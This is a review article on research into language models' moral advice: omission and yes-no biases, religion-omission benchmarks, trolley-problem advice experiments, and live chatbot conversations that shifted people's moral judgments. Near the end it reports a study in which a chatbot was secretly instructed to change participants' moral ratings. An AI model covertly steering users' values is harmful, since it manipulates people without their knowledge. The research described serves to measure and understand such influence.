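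Researchers need two versions of each dilemma to tell a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have him kill the deer. In the other, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who wants the deer put down should answer yes and then no, and someone who wants it spared should answer no and then yes. Two noes leave the deer alive in one version and dead in the other, so Lee and colleagues count them as omission bias. They count two yeses as a bias toward action.

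Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 such pairs. Gemma 3 12B answered no twice in 55 percent of pairs and GPT-4o mini in 45 percent, compared with 11 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini also answered yes twice in 23 percent of pairs, so its low figure does not make it the most consistent. Within each family, the larger model had less omission bias. The researchers had deliberately picked dilemmas on which ethical theories disagree. On the scenarios they left out, the average rate was about 12 percent instead of 30, so the problem occurs mostly in contested cases.

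Newer models have different leanings. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. The models said whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. On a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without reasoning first and about −0.2 when it reasoned. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored close to zero. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna leaned toward whichever option affirmed the question, by 0.42 on a similar scale. Every model showed at least one such bias, and the biases were largest when the model was nearly undecided.

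Huang's most encouraging result came when models stated their decision in their own words. Two other models that read the replies agreed on the verdict 99.3 percent of the time, and the verdicts closely tracked the positions the original models took on numerical scales. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found instability in free-form replies, but they sent a story and left the model to choose what kind of reply to give, while Huang asked for a decision. A user may therefore get a steadier verdict by asking for one outright.

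### Famous cases are a poor test

Huang used established dilemmas, which may well have been in the models' training data. The trolley problem shows why this matters. ChatGPT gave contradictory advice on it in December 2022. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports that by May 2023, when its experiment was run, ChatGPT reliably recognised the dilemma and no longer advised for or against sacrificing one person to save others.

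An assistant that always declines to take sides on the trolley problem scores 100 percent for consistency. That score is a poor guide to how consistent the assistant will be on a wedding dispute that it has never seen and will probably offer a view on. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from early 2025 partly to reduce the chance that the models had already been trained on them and the forum's verdicts.

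A close correlation with human opinion can mislead in a similar way. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two older OpenAI models' predictions with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated with the human ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations, and the models tended to rate good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. An assistant with this leaning could rank acts correctly and still judge a minor wrong too harshly.

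### Advice that leaves religion out

An assistant's advice can be consistent and still omit the same thing every time, such as religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with the AllFaith benchmark, 150 questions on subjects such as grief, forgiveness, marriage and honesty. None mentions religion. An answer got full credit for any reference to a religion, religious practice or religious leader. On average, 27 models from the main American and Chinese developers and others earned credit on about 8 percent of questions.

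For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,125 Americans. Each rated ten questions from 1 to 5 on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. The average rating was around 3, or "maybe". Ratings were higher among more religious people, but even non-religious respondents gave moderate ratings.

The benchmark overstates the gap, because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most. The survey also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, and respondents may expect something different from a chatbot. Across all 343 questions, a fairer test, the correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour was only 0.26. The models were not much more likely to mention religion where people most expected it.

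Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion as relevant to abstract questions, such as what happens after death, but neglect it in practical ones about marriage or addiction. Their evidence for this contrast is less clear than their evidence that models omit religion overall. Their discussion lists grief and happiness among the topics where models mentioned religion least, but their results section lists both among the topics with higher scores.

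In one of their examples, someone writes that they made many mistakes in the past year and asks what to do. GPT-5.4 recommends listing the mistakes, fixing what can still be fixed and apologising to anyone hurt. Wingate and colleagues object that the reply leaves out confession, repentance and absolution, which religious traditions developed for this situation. They present the reply as containing no religion, although it suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others. They also count a plain scientific answer to "How old is the universe?" as an omission.

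There is a reasonable case for models not mentioning religion. A user who has just lost a parent may feel that a chatbot that brings up prayer is trying to convert her, and the chatbot usually doesn't know which faith, if any, she holds. Wingate and colleagues accept that unprompted mentions of religion can seem like proselytising, but they argue that secular advice isn't neutral either, since recommending a therapist but never an imam is also a choice about which help counts. As a compromise, they suggest that the assistant mention religious support as one possibility or ask whether the user would like it. Asking seems better, because it lets the user decide and requires only a short reply.

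### How people rate the advice

People generally think highly of moral advice from chatbots. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". In the study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to Scientific American, they found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder reports no significant difference in how nuanced the two seemed. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers who studied omission bias, describes GPT-4o's advantage as slight.

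An earlier experiment compared GPT-4 with a weaker human group, university students. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults read moral evaluations by both without being told who had written which, and rated GPT-4's higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style. If that is right, raters were partly rewarding good prose, which makes advice easier to follow but no better reasoned.

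People can also rate the same advice differently depending on who it is attributed to. In an experiment by Krügel and colleagues, some participants read advice attributed to ChatGPT, and others read the same words attributed to an unnamed "moral advisor". Among those who followed the advice, the ChatGPT group rated it more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6), even though they credited ChatGPT with less moral authority.

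The more basic difficulty is that a rater usually sees only one answer to each dilemma. An assistant could decide by coin toss whether the woman should have gone to the wedding, then write an excellent argument for whichever side came up. Raters who saw either argument might call it thoughtful and trustworthy, and they would have no way to know that the verdict was random. In Dolan's article, Maier argues that developers who tune their models on people's ratings of single responses cannot detect these biases and need to test for inconsistent answers directly.

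Comparing a chatbot's advice with an expert's doesn't show whether it is correct either. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned to advise doctors from a medical ethicist's judgments. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one particular ethicist would recommend. Medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and even whole ethical frameworks. If GPT-4o had matched Appiah on every dilemma, that would only have shown that it could imitate him well.

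Some researchers would therefore assess more than the verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that tests of whether models match human judgments may miss the reasoning that real advice requires. One alternative is MoReBench, which has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*. Graders can then give a model credit for noticing whom a decision would hurt, whatever its final answer. Experts can disagree about criteria too, but they will probably find it easier to agree that an answer should consider the sister's side than to agree on who was right.

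### Whether inconsistency is a defect

When thoughtful people disagree about a dilemma, an assistant that gives different users different answers may not be wrong in any particular case. Much of the measured inconsistency involves such dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts blaming both sides or neither changed 2.7 times as often as verdicts blaming one side.

But someone who asks two friends can see that they disagree, while a user who asks an assistant once sees only one verdict. If an assistant would clear the woman of blame six times out of ten, its own answers imply that her case is close, and it could be consistent without taking a side by telling her so every time. Its confidence of tone is also a poor guide, since the models in the same study wrote with more certainty when the same facts were told in the third person.

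Whether a change of verdict is a fault also depends on what caused it. Answering "no" to both questions about the deer can be a principled position. Someone who, like Foot, puts the duty not to injure above the duty to aid might think it is not her place either to order the killing or to prevent it. Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as bias by definition, so their figures may include some defensible answers. Answering "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" is harder to defend, because both questions are about the same act. A person with no opinion could truthfully give both answers, but a user who asks only whether the assistant approves will take "no" as advice against the act.

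## Experiments with fixed advice on the trolley problem

An assistant's inconsistent moral advice matters little if people ignore it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether ChatGPT's advice influences people by showing them contradictory answers it had given about sacrificing one person to save five. They collected the answers on 14 December 2022, starting a new conversation before each question so that no reply could depend on an earlier one, and kept three in favour of the sacrifice and three against.

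Because the experiment used saved answers, participants could not reply, ask for reasons or describe a problem of their own, as they could with a real assistant. But saved answers let the researchers know exactly what advice each person had read and give opposite advice to groups that were otherwise alike.

### Opposite advice on the bridge

A week later, 1,851 US residents took a five-minute online survey for $1.25. Each person read either the switch or the bridge dilemma with one of the six answers, then judged whether the sacrifice was right. Some saw the answer as part of a conversation with ChatGPT, which the survey described as a chatbot. Others saw the same words attributed to a "moral advisor", with no mention of ChatGPT. Participants were randomly assigned to 24 groups, one for each combination of the two dilemmas, two sides, two sources and three versions of each side's answer.

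The survey also asked participants who had advised them and which side the advice supported. Krügel and colleagues had announced in advance that they would exclude anyone who got either question wrong, which left only 767 people, or 41 percent.

In the bridge dilemma, 63 percent of people ChatGPT advised to push the man thought it right to do so, compared with 25 percent of those it advised not to, so the majority view depended on which of ChatGPT's contradictory answers people read. Among people advised by the moral advisor, the figures were 72 and 17 percent. The advice also shifted judgments in the switch dilemma, though less strongly.

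Krügel and colleagues describe the effect as almost the same for both sources. The gap between the two groups was 38 percentage points for ChatGPT and 55 for the moral advisor. If the source made no difference, a difference this large between the two gaps would occur by chance about one time in twenty (p = 0.054). Telling people that their advisor was a chatbot clearly did not stop the advice from influencing them, but it may have weakened the influence somewhat.

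### Whether people noticed the influence

The survey then asked people whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80 percent said yes. Krügel and colleagues checked these answers by reconstructing each person's unadvised judgment, keeping the judgment of anyone who said yes and reversing it for anyone who said no. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the groups should have held similar views before reading the advice. If people could discount the advice correctly, the reconstructed judgments would be about equal whichever advice they had read. Instead, they still leaned towards the advice, in both dilemmas and with both sources.

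The 80 percent figure alone would not show that people underestimated the influence. A gap of 38 points means that at least 38 percent of people would have judged differently depending on which answer they read. For each of them, only one of the two answers would have changed the judgment they would have reached alone, and each person read only one answer. The advice could therefore have produced the gap by changing the judgments of about 19 percent. If all of those people had admitted it, the judgments people said they would have made without advice would have come out at about 44 percent in both groups.

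Across the whole experiment, 20 percent of participants said they would have judged differently without the advice, roughly enough to account for the advice's effect. But the gap reconstructed from participants' answers shrank by a statistically significant amount in only one case, the moral advisor's advice on the bridge dilemma. Presumably, many of the people who admitted an influence had not been swayed, and many who had been swayed denied it. Some may have known that the advice influenced them but denied it to appear consistent, which the survey could not detect.

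Participants were more likely to see the advice's influence on others than on themselves. Only 67 percent thought the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79 percent considered themselves more ethical than the others.

### Advice without an argument

In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues ran a follow-up on the bridge dilemma alone to test whether ChatGPT had swayed people because it argued well. They considered its arguments well phrased but not especially deep, though participants could still have found them convincing. They used one answer for each side, each with one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. Some participants read the whole answer, and others read it without the argument. The analysis covered 1,269 people who had passed the same two checks.

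The table gives the share who thought it right to push the man.

| Experiment | Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | ChatGPT, with argument | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| December 2022 | Moral advisor, with argument | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT, bare advice | 77% | 23% | 54 |
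| May 2023 | Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| May 2023 | Moral advisor, bare advice | 78% | 19% | 59 |

Bare advice worked at least as well as argued advice, and none of the differences between the two was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that adding ChatGPT's argument changed the gap by somewhere between −25 and +3 points, so the argument may have weakened the advice and is unlikely to have strengthened it much. For the moral advisor, the range is about −15 to +11 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

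The table also gives some reason to think the source mattered. When the advice came with an argument, the moral advisor's gap was 17 points larger than ChatGPT's in the first experiment and 14 points larger in the second. Krügel and colleagues found no significant difference in the second, but they tested the advice for and against pushing separately. If the gaps from both experiments are pooled, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People probably discounted ChatGPT's advice a little when it came with an argument, though the difference was only 5 points when it didn't.

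The same team had found earlier that bare advice can influence decisions even when its source is disreputable. The slides *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) summarise three experiments in which about 1,600 people had to choose between loyalty to a friend and duty. An algorithm's advice influenced them as much as an impartial human advisor's, even when the researchers told them that the algorithm based its advice on convicted criminals.

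### Relief from a hard choice

Krügel and colleagues conclude that the dilemma itself makes people receptive to advice. Both options are bad and choosing between them is distressing, so advice offers a way out, whoever gives it and whether or not it comes with reasons. Afterwards, people justify following it by telling themselves that the advisor had authority or that the advice made sense. The version published in 2026, *Justification optional*, is more cautious and proposes only that advice "might offer" an easy escape.

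The ratings that people gave after their judgments help to test this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument than without (3.95 against 3.29), and the same was true of the moral advisor's advice. They also credited the moral advisor with more authority than ChatGPT (2.91 against 2.28). If plausibility drove their judgments, the argued advice should have influenced them more, but it did not. The moral advisor's greater authority should also have given it considerably more influence than ChatGPT, but the difference was modest at best. Neither plausibility nor authority therefore explains the advice's influence well.

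The evidence that people rationalised their choice afterwards is weaker. It rests on those who followed the advice. Among them, the ChatGPT group rated the same words as more plausible than the moral advisor group did. Krügel and colleagues infer that the ChatGPT group raised their ratings to make up for ChatGPT's lack of authority. They think it unlikely that people instead followed ChatGPT because they already found its advice plausible, since random assignment should have made the groups alike.

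But random assignment only makes the full groups alike, and this comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. If people want a better reason to follow a chatbot than to follow a moral advisor, those who follow the chatbot will be the ones who found its advice especially plausible, even if the full groups found both sources' advice equally plausible. The full groups' ratings of the argued advice differed by 0.19 points, compared with 0.52 among the followers. Rationalisation could produce that pattern too, so the ratings do not show whether participants found the advice plausible before or after deciding to follow it.

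The experiment also did not measure whether the advice relieved people's distress. Researchers could test this directly by asking people how distressed they felt before and after the advice, or by comparing an agonising choice with an easy one.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Research on everyday dilemmas suggests that distress is not needed. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) includes a dilemma about an old laptop. Someone has agreed to sell it to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. In the last of three experiments, 663 people in Britain rated what should be done in a dilemma like this, from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). They then asked a chatbot about other problems. Finally, the chatbot advised them to take the selfish option, using advice the researchers had prepared.

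One group read good reasons for the advice, for example that the extra money could pay for education. Another read the recommendation without reasons, padded to about the same length with a neutral description of the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. The advice worked equally well with good reasons and with none, and the average answer across those two groups moved towards selfishness, from 25.3 to 16.9. The absurd reasons backfired, moving answers about 7 points towards keeping the promise.

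People were reading the advice at least closely enough to notice that something was badly wrong with it. Landes and colleagues suggest that people check advice for obvious faults and follow it if it seems good enough. This fits the results better than the idea that people in a dilemma will accept any advice, because the shift occurred even when the decision was about selling a laptop, which is hardly agonising. People may follow advice to save effort as readily as to escape distress.

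The other two experiments tested how much the advisor's reputation matters. In the first, 189 people read advice that came either from ChatGPT or, supposedly, from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but both advisors influenced them equally. In the second, some of the 490 participants first got ridiculous answers from the chatbot. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants to deal with idle teammates on a group project. These participants trusted the chatbot less, but its later, sensible-sounding advice on the laptop or a used car influenced them as much as it influenced people who had seen only good answers.

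As in the trolley experiments, people seemed largely unaware of the influence. In the last experiment, most said the chatbot had not affected their answer, and participants were about equally likely to say this whether it had given good reasons, absurd reasons or none. But the shifts were small, and Landes and colleagues call them "far from overriding". A change of 8 points on a 100-point scale cannot be compared directly with a gap of 38 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, but it suggests that the bridge results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary life.

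### Adding a group without advice

Neither of the bridge experiments by Krügel and colleagues included people who judged the dilemma without advice. The results therefore show how much judgments differed between participants who received advice for and against pushing, but not which advice changed them. If 25 percent of the participants would have approved of the push without advice, ChatGPT's advice against it had no effect, and its advice in favour produced the whole difference. If half would have approved, as in the international average that Awad and colleagues report, both kinds of advice had an effect, and the advice against pushing had the larger one.

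Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added the missing comparison group, people who read no advice, in a study in Japan. Of the 111 people in that group, 50.5 percent approved of throwing the switch and 22.5 percent approved of pushing the man. A separate sample of 1,814 people read advice written by GPT-4, which Ikeda attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. Each person then made one of four decisions, two of which were the trolley dilemmas. Ikeda used ratings from eight students to choose equally persuasive texts for opposite sides.

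The advice shifted people's judgments in its direction in the switch dilemma but had no significant effect in the bridge dilemma, regardless of which side it took or who supposedly gave it. This null result is important because Krügel and colleagues found their strongest effects in the bridge dilemma.

Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not overcome people's strong aversion to pushing someone, and that Japanese people may be especially hard to persuade out of it. A later Japanese study casts doubt on the cultural explanation, since more than a third of its participants reversed their verdicts on the same dilemma. Ikeda's test could also easily have missed a moderate effect, because it compared five groups of only about 110 people each. Ikeda kept every respondent in the analysis, whereas Krügel and colleagues dropped 59 percent of theirs. If the dropped respondents had ignored the advice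 completely, ChatGPT's 38-point gap would have been only about 16 points in the whole sample.

The direction of the effect is also unclear. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, compared people who received advice with a control group on nine sacrificial dilemmas. Deontological advice, which opposed the sacrifice, reliably increased refusals, while utilitarian advice had little effect. Advice from AI and from humans was equally effective, both in this study and in a second one on twenty everyday dilemmas. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people moved towards an AI's advice, especially when it was deontological, even though they trusted human advisors more.

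These findings are hard to reconcile with the bridge results. If Americans start close to the 22.5 percent in Ikeda's sample, nearly all the movement that Krügel and colleagues found came from utilitarian advice, which had little effect in Wolff's study. A higher starting point would remove the conflict, but nobody measured it.

### The people who failed the checks

Dropping 59 percent of the sample leaves fewer people to analyse and can also make the groups less comparable. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the moment of assignment, but Krügel and colleagues asked the checking questions after people had read the advice and made their judgment, so the advice could affect who passed. One question was which side the advice had taken, and a careless reader might well assume that it had agreed with her.

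A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the advice has no effect, and 40 of every 100 people approve of the push whatever they read. Suppose also that 60 percent of those who agree with the advice remember it correctly, but only 30 percent of those who disagree do. In the group advised to push, 24 of the 40 who approve and 18 of the 60 who do not will pass the check, so approval among those who remain is 24 out of 42, or 57 percent. In the group advised against pushing, 12 who approve and 36 who do not will pass, so approval is 12 out of 48, or 25 percent. Excluding people who fail the check has created a 32-point gap between the groups.

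There is no evidence that this happened, and the researchers fixed the rule in advance, so they could not choose exclusions to suit the result. But the follow-up used the same checks, so it would have repeated the error if there was one. Krügel and colleagues could settle this by reporting the results for everyone they assigned to a group.

Selection cannot explain all the evidence on advice. Ikeda excluded nobody and still found an effect on the switch dilemma, and Landes and colleagues excluded only about 4 percent of participants in their last experiment. It therefore seems safe to say that a few sentences of fixed advice can shift moral judgments. The very large gaps on the bridge dilemma are much less certain, because they come from two experiments that both have this selection problem.

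### Counterarguments to a verdict already given

The trolley experiments described so far gave people advice before they had given a verdict. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked for a verdict first and then argued against it. Their participants, 56 Japanese students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83, rated how appropriate the sacrifice was in both dilemmas on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate". An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing a counterargument, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. The participants read the counterargument aloud and judged again.

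About a third of participants moved to the opposite side of the scale, 32 percent on the switch dilemma and 37 percent on the bridge dilemma. Older people reversed more often than younger ones (39 versus 23 percent on the switch, 41 versus 32 percent on the bridge), though the overall age difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). On the bridge dilemma, older adults who reversed had scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who didn't. Age was hard to separate from inexperience with language models, because 47 of the 56 students had used one before but only 9 of the 74 older people had.

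Tamura and colleagues compare their reversal rates with research in which people give other people's advice a weight of 20 to 30 percent. But a weight measures how far someone moves towards an advisor's position, while a reversal rate is the share of people who end up on the other side. A reversal could also be slight, since moving one step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counts as a reversal.

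The study had no group that read a human's counterargument, so it cannot show that a chatbot's argument is more persuasive than a person's. It also had no group that judged twice without reading a counterargument. Some people would presumably have changed their answers on reflection, so the study cannot show how many of the reversals the counterargument caused. Wolff's fourth study compared advice from AI and from humans. Many people revised their first decision when advice opposed it, and the two sources had comparable effects.

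Tamura and colleagues also examined which people changed their judgments. In both dilemmas, people who had found their first judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. In the switch dilemma, people who were less confident in that judgment were also more likely to do so. General trust in AI made no difference. Ikeda likewise found that people who worry about making wrong decisions were more likely to change their answers after advice from either ChatGPT or an expert, and that trust in AI did not matter. These findings are some of the better evidence for the relief explanation because they link the advice's influence to the difficulty of the choice. They would fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that people who are unsure treat any opinion as information.

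In their first paper, Krügel and colleagues doubted that developers could train chatbots to decline every moral question, because everyday dilemmas are too varied to recognise reliably. They suggested teaching users about the limits of AI instead, for example by encouraging them to ask for arguments on the other side. Users who do this might weigh both cases, or might follow whichever they read last. Wolff's third study offers some encouragement. When people saw conflicting advice from an AI and a human side by side, they judged it by its content and how helpful it seemed rather than by its source.

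### From the trolley to a real question

Participants may also follow advice to please the researcher. If a survey presents a dilemma and a recommendation together, they could easily think they are supposed to use the recommendation. That would explain why advice works as well without an argument as with one, and why its source matters so little. The pressure was probably strongest in Tamura's study, where the experimenter sat with each participant and repeated their original answer before playing the counterargument.

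A wish to please the experimenters does not easily explain other results, though. It should have moved people in Japan on both the switch and bridge dilemmas, but Ikeda found an effect only on the switch. People who only wanted to please Landes and colleagues would not have moved away from the advice when its reasons were absurd, unless they took the absurdity as a hint to reject it. The wish to please probably inflates the effects, but it is unlikely to be their only cause.

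The advice dates from 2022, but its age matters less than it might seem. The same words worked at least as well when they were attributed to a moral advisor, and a bare recommendation to push a man off a bridge reads much the same whoever writes it. How often an assistant would give that recommendation has changed, however. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put the bridge dilemma to two later models 1,000 times each and required a yes or no answer. GPT-4o never recommended the push, while o1-mini recommended it in 40 percent of its replies.

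A larger problem is that few people have a settled opinion about pushing strangers off bridges, and nothing happens to them if they choose badly. The woman who missed her sister's wedding has known her sister all her life and will have to live with her decision, so she might be harder to persuade than someone who first saw the question a minute ago. But she might also be easier to persuade, because she asked for advice and the participants did not.

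Participants in the trolley experiments received advice only once and gave their judgments within minutes, so the experiments could not show whether people eventually adopt an advisor's moral outlook or whether any effect lasts for weeks. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which military cadets received fixed recommendations from AI advisors, proposes repeating advice across many dilemmas to find out whether people come to share the advisor's outlook.

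## Experiments with live conversation and delayed follow-up

Two studies from April 2026 used live conversations instead of fixed advice and retested people two weeks later. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss moral dilemmas with a chatbot that argued from a single ethical theory. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people discuss minor wrongs with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings. Both teams reported lasting effects and have good evidence that the conversations changed judgments immediately, but Lyu and colleagues have much stronger evidence that the changes lasted.

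### A deontological chatbot and a utilitarian one

Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one instructed to follow deontological principles and the other utilitarian ones. Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned 60 of them to the deontological chatbot and 64 to the utilitarian one. Participants discussed each dilemma with their chatbot, then judged whether the act described in the dilemma was appropriate. They averaged about two and a half exchanges per dilemma, or 49 in all. Two weeks after these conversations, they judged the same 20 dilemmas again without a chatbot.

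The researchers wanted to know why people accepted a sacrifice, as well as how often. Someone might accept it because she cares about saving more lives, or because harming people doesn't trouble her much. To separate these reasons, the researchers used process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski (2013) brought to moral dilemmas in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*.

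The method needs two versions of each dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) gives the example of a car accident. In one version, a driver can avoid a mother and her child only by swerving into an old woman. A utilitarian would swerve, while someone who refuses to cause harm would not. In the other version, the driver would swerve into a group of children instead. That would do more harm than good, so neither of them would swerve.

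Let C be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the harm brings no net benefit, and I the share she rejects when it does. The method assumes that the outcome settles her verdict with probability U, her utilitarian inclination. When the outcome doesn't settle it, an aversion to causing harm makes her reject the act with probability D, her deontological inclination. Otherwise, she accepts it. This gives two equations:

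C = U + (1 − U) × D

I = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U = C − I, and rearranging the second gives D = I / (1 − U). Suppose a group rejects 85 percent of the pointless harms and 55 percent of the beneficial ones. Then U = 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30, and D = 0.55 / 0.70, or about 0.79.

Suppose another group also rejects 55 percent of the beneficial harms, but only 60 percent of the pointless ones. Its U is 0.05 and its D about 0.58. Both groups accept 45 percent of the beneficial harms, so a count of utilitarian answers would score them the same, even though the second group hardly distinguishes between harm that does some good and harm that does none.

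D can't be calculated for a perfect utilitarian, who rejects every pointless harm and accepts every beneficial one, because her U is 1 and the formula would require dividing by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded one such person from their first study and four from their second.

### What remained after two weeks

Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. The table gives the average scores.

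| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Directly after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

D cannot be negative under the formula, so these scores must have been rescaled. Researchers often standardise both inclinations before analysing them, as in *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making*. Here, the averages across both groups and all three sessions are almost exactly zero, so a score of 0.60 probably means 0.60 standard deviations above the overall average. The rescaled scores make the groups easy to compare but don't show how many verdicts changed.

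The usual measure of such a gap is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by d = 0.90 in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.90 means that a random person from the deontological chatbot's group has a 74 percent chance of scoring higher on deontological inclination than a random person from the other group. At 0.53, the chance is 65 percent.

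Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. That is fair for utilitarian inclination, where the gap between the groups shrank by about a fifth, but the gap in deontological inclination shrank by about two fifths. They also suggest that utilitarian shifts last better than deontological ones, because only the deontological decline was statistically significant. But the declines were 0.23 and 0.16, a difference too small to give that claim much support.

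The first study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show exactly how far each chatbot moved people from the judgments they would otherwise have made. But both groups judged the same dilemmas three times, so practice, boredom and second thoughts should have affected them equally. The gap between the groups is therefore good evidence that the chatbots' arguments made a difference, even two weeks later.

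Much of the change after the chatbot conversations was still there two weeks later, and research on people who receive no advice also suggests that this is unusual. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. Some judgments changed between the first two sessions, but those changes tended not to persist to the third, according to a blog post on the study, *how stable are moral judgments* (2022). Ordinary changes of mind on these dilemmas therefore seem to be mostly noise.

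It is less clear what lasted. Lyu and colleagues write of "deep internalization", but the retest used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed. Someone who had decided with the chatbot's help that the driver should swerve could simply have remembered her decision. After two weeks she might have forgotten many details, but probably not a verdict she had argued about. Using new dilemmas at the final session would have shown whether people had adopted a way of reasoning or only a set of answers.

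### From dilemmas to policies

The second study by Lyu and colleagues tested whether the chatbots' influence spread to questions they had not discussed, and added the control group that the first study lacked. Of 274 Americans, 92 discussed the dilemmas with the deontological chatbot, 85 discussed them with the utilitarian one, and 97 judged them alone. Everyone then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each one and how likely they were to vote for it. The policies included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on private gun ownership, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists.

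People who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on deontological inclination than the control group (d = 0.77), and those who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored higher on utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67). The deontological chatbot also lowered utilitarian inclination, which it had not clearly done in the first study, by about as much as it raised deontological inclination. Lyu and colleagues then estimated how much these shifts affected support for the policies. By raising deontological inclination, the deontological chatbot reduced agreement with 10 of the policies, by between 0.22 and 0.52 points, and willingness to vote for all 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on support for any policy.

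These indirect effects are weaker evidence than they sound. An indirect effect is the product of two numbers, how much the chatbot changed the inclination and how strongly the inclination is correlated with opinions about the policy. The deontological chatbot raised deontological inclination by 0.63, so an indirect effect of −0.52 on abortion rights implies that each additional unit went with about 0.8 points less agreement. Random assignment supports only the first number. The second is a correlation that could easily have existed before anyone used a chatbot. For example, religious people might both score higher on deontological inclination and oppose abortion. In that case, raising someone's score with an hour of dilemmas need not change her view of abortion.

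A more direct test would compare the groups' average policy ratings, since random assignment guards against confounding in that comparison. It matters more here than the indirect effects that the researchers presented as their main results.

Even if the policy effects are real, they may have little to do with deontology. The group that used the deontological chatbot became less favourable to abortion rights, the death penalty, gun restrictions and conscription. Few moral outlooks would lead someone to oppose all four, but a general reluctance to approve of things would. Each policy was new, so rejecting it meant leaving things as they were. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people who fear breaking a moral rule prefer not to act.

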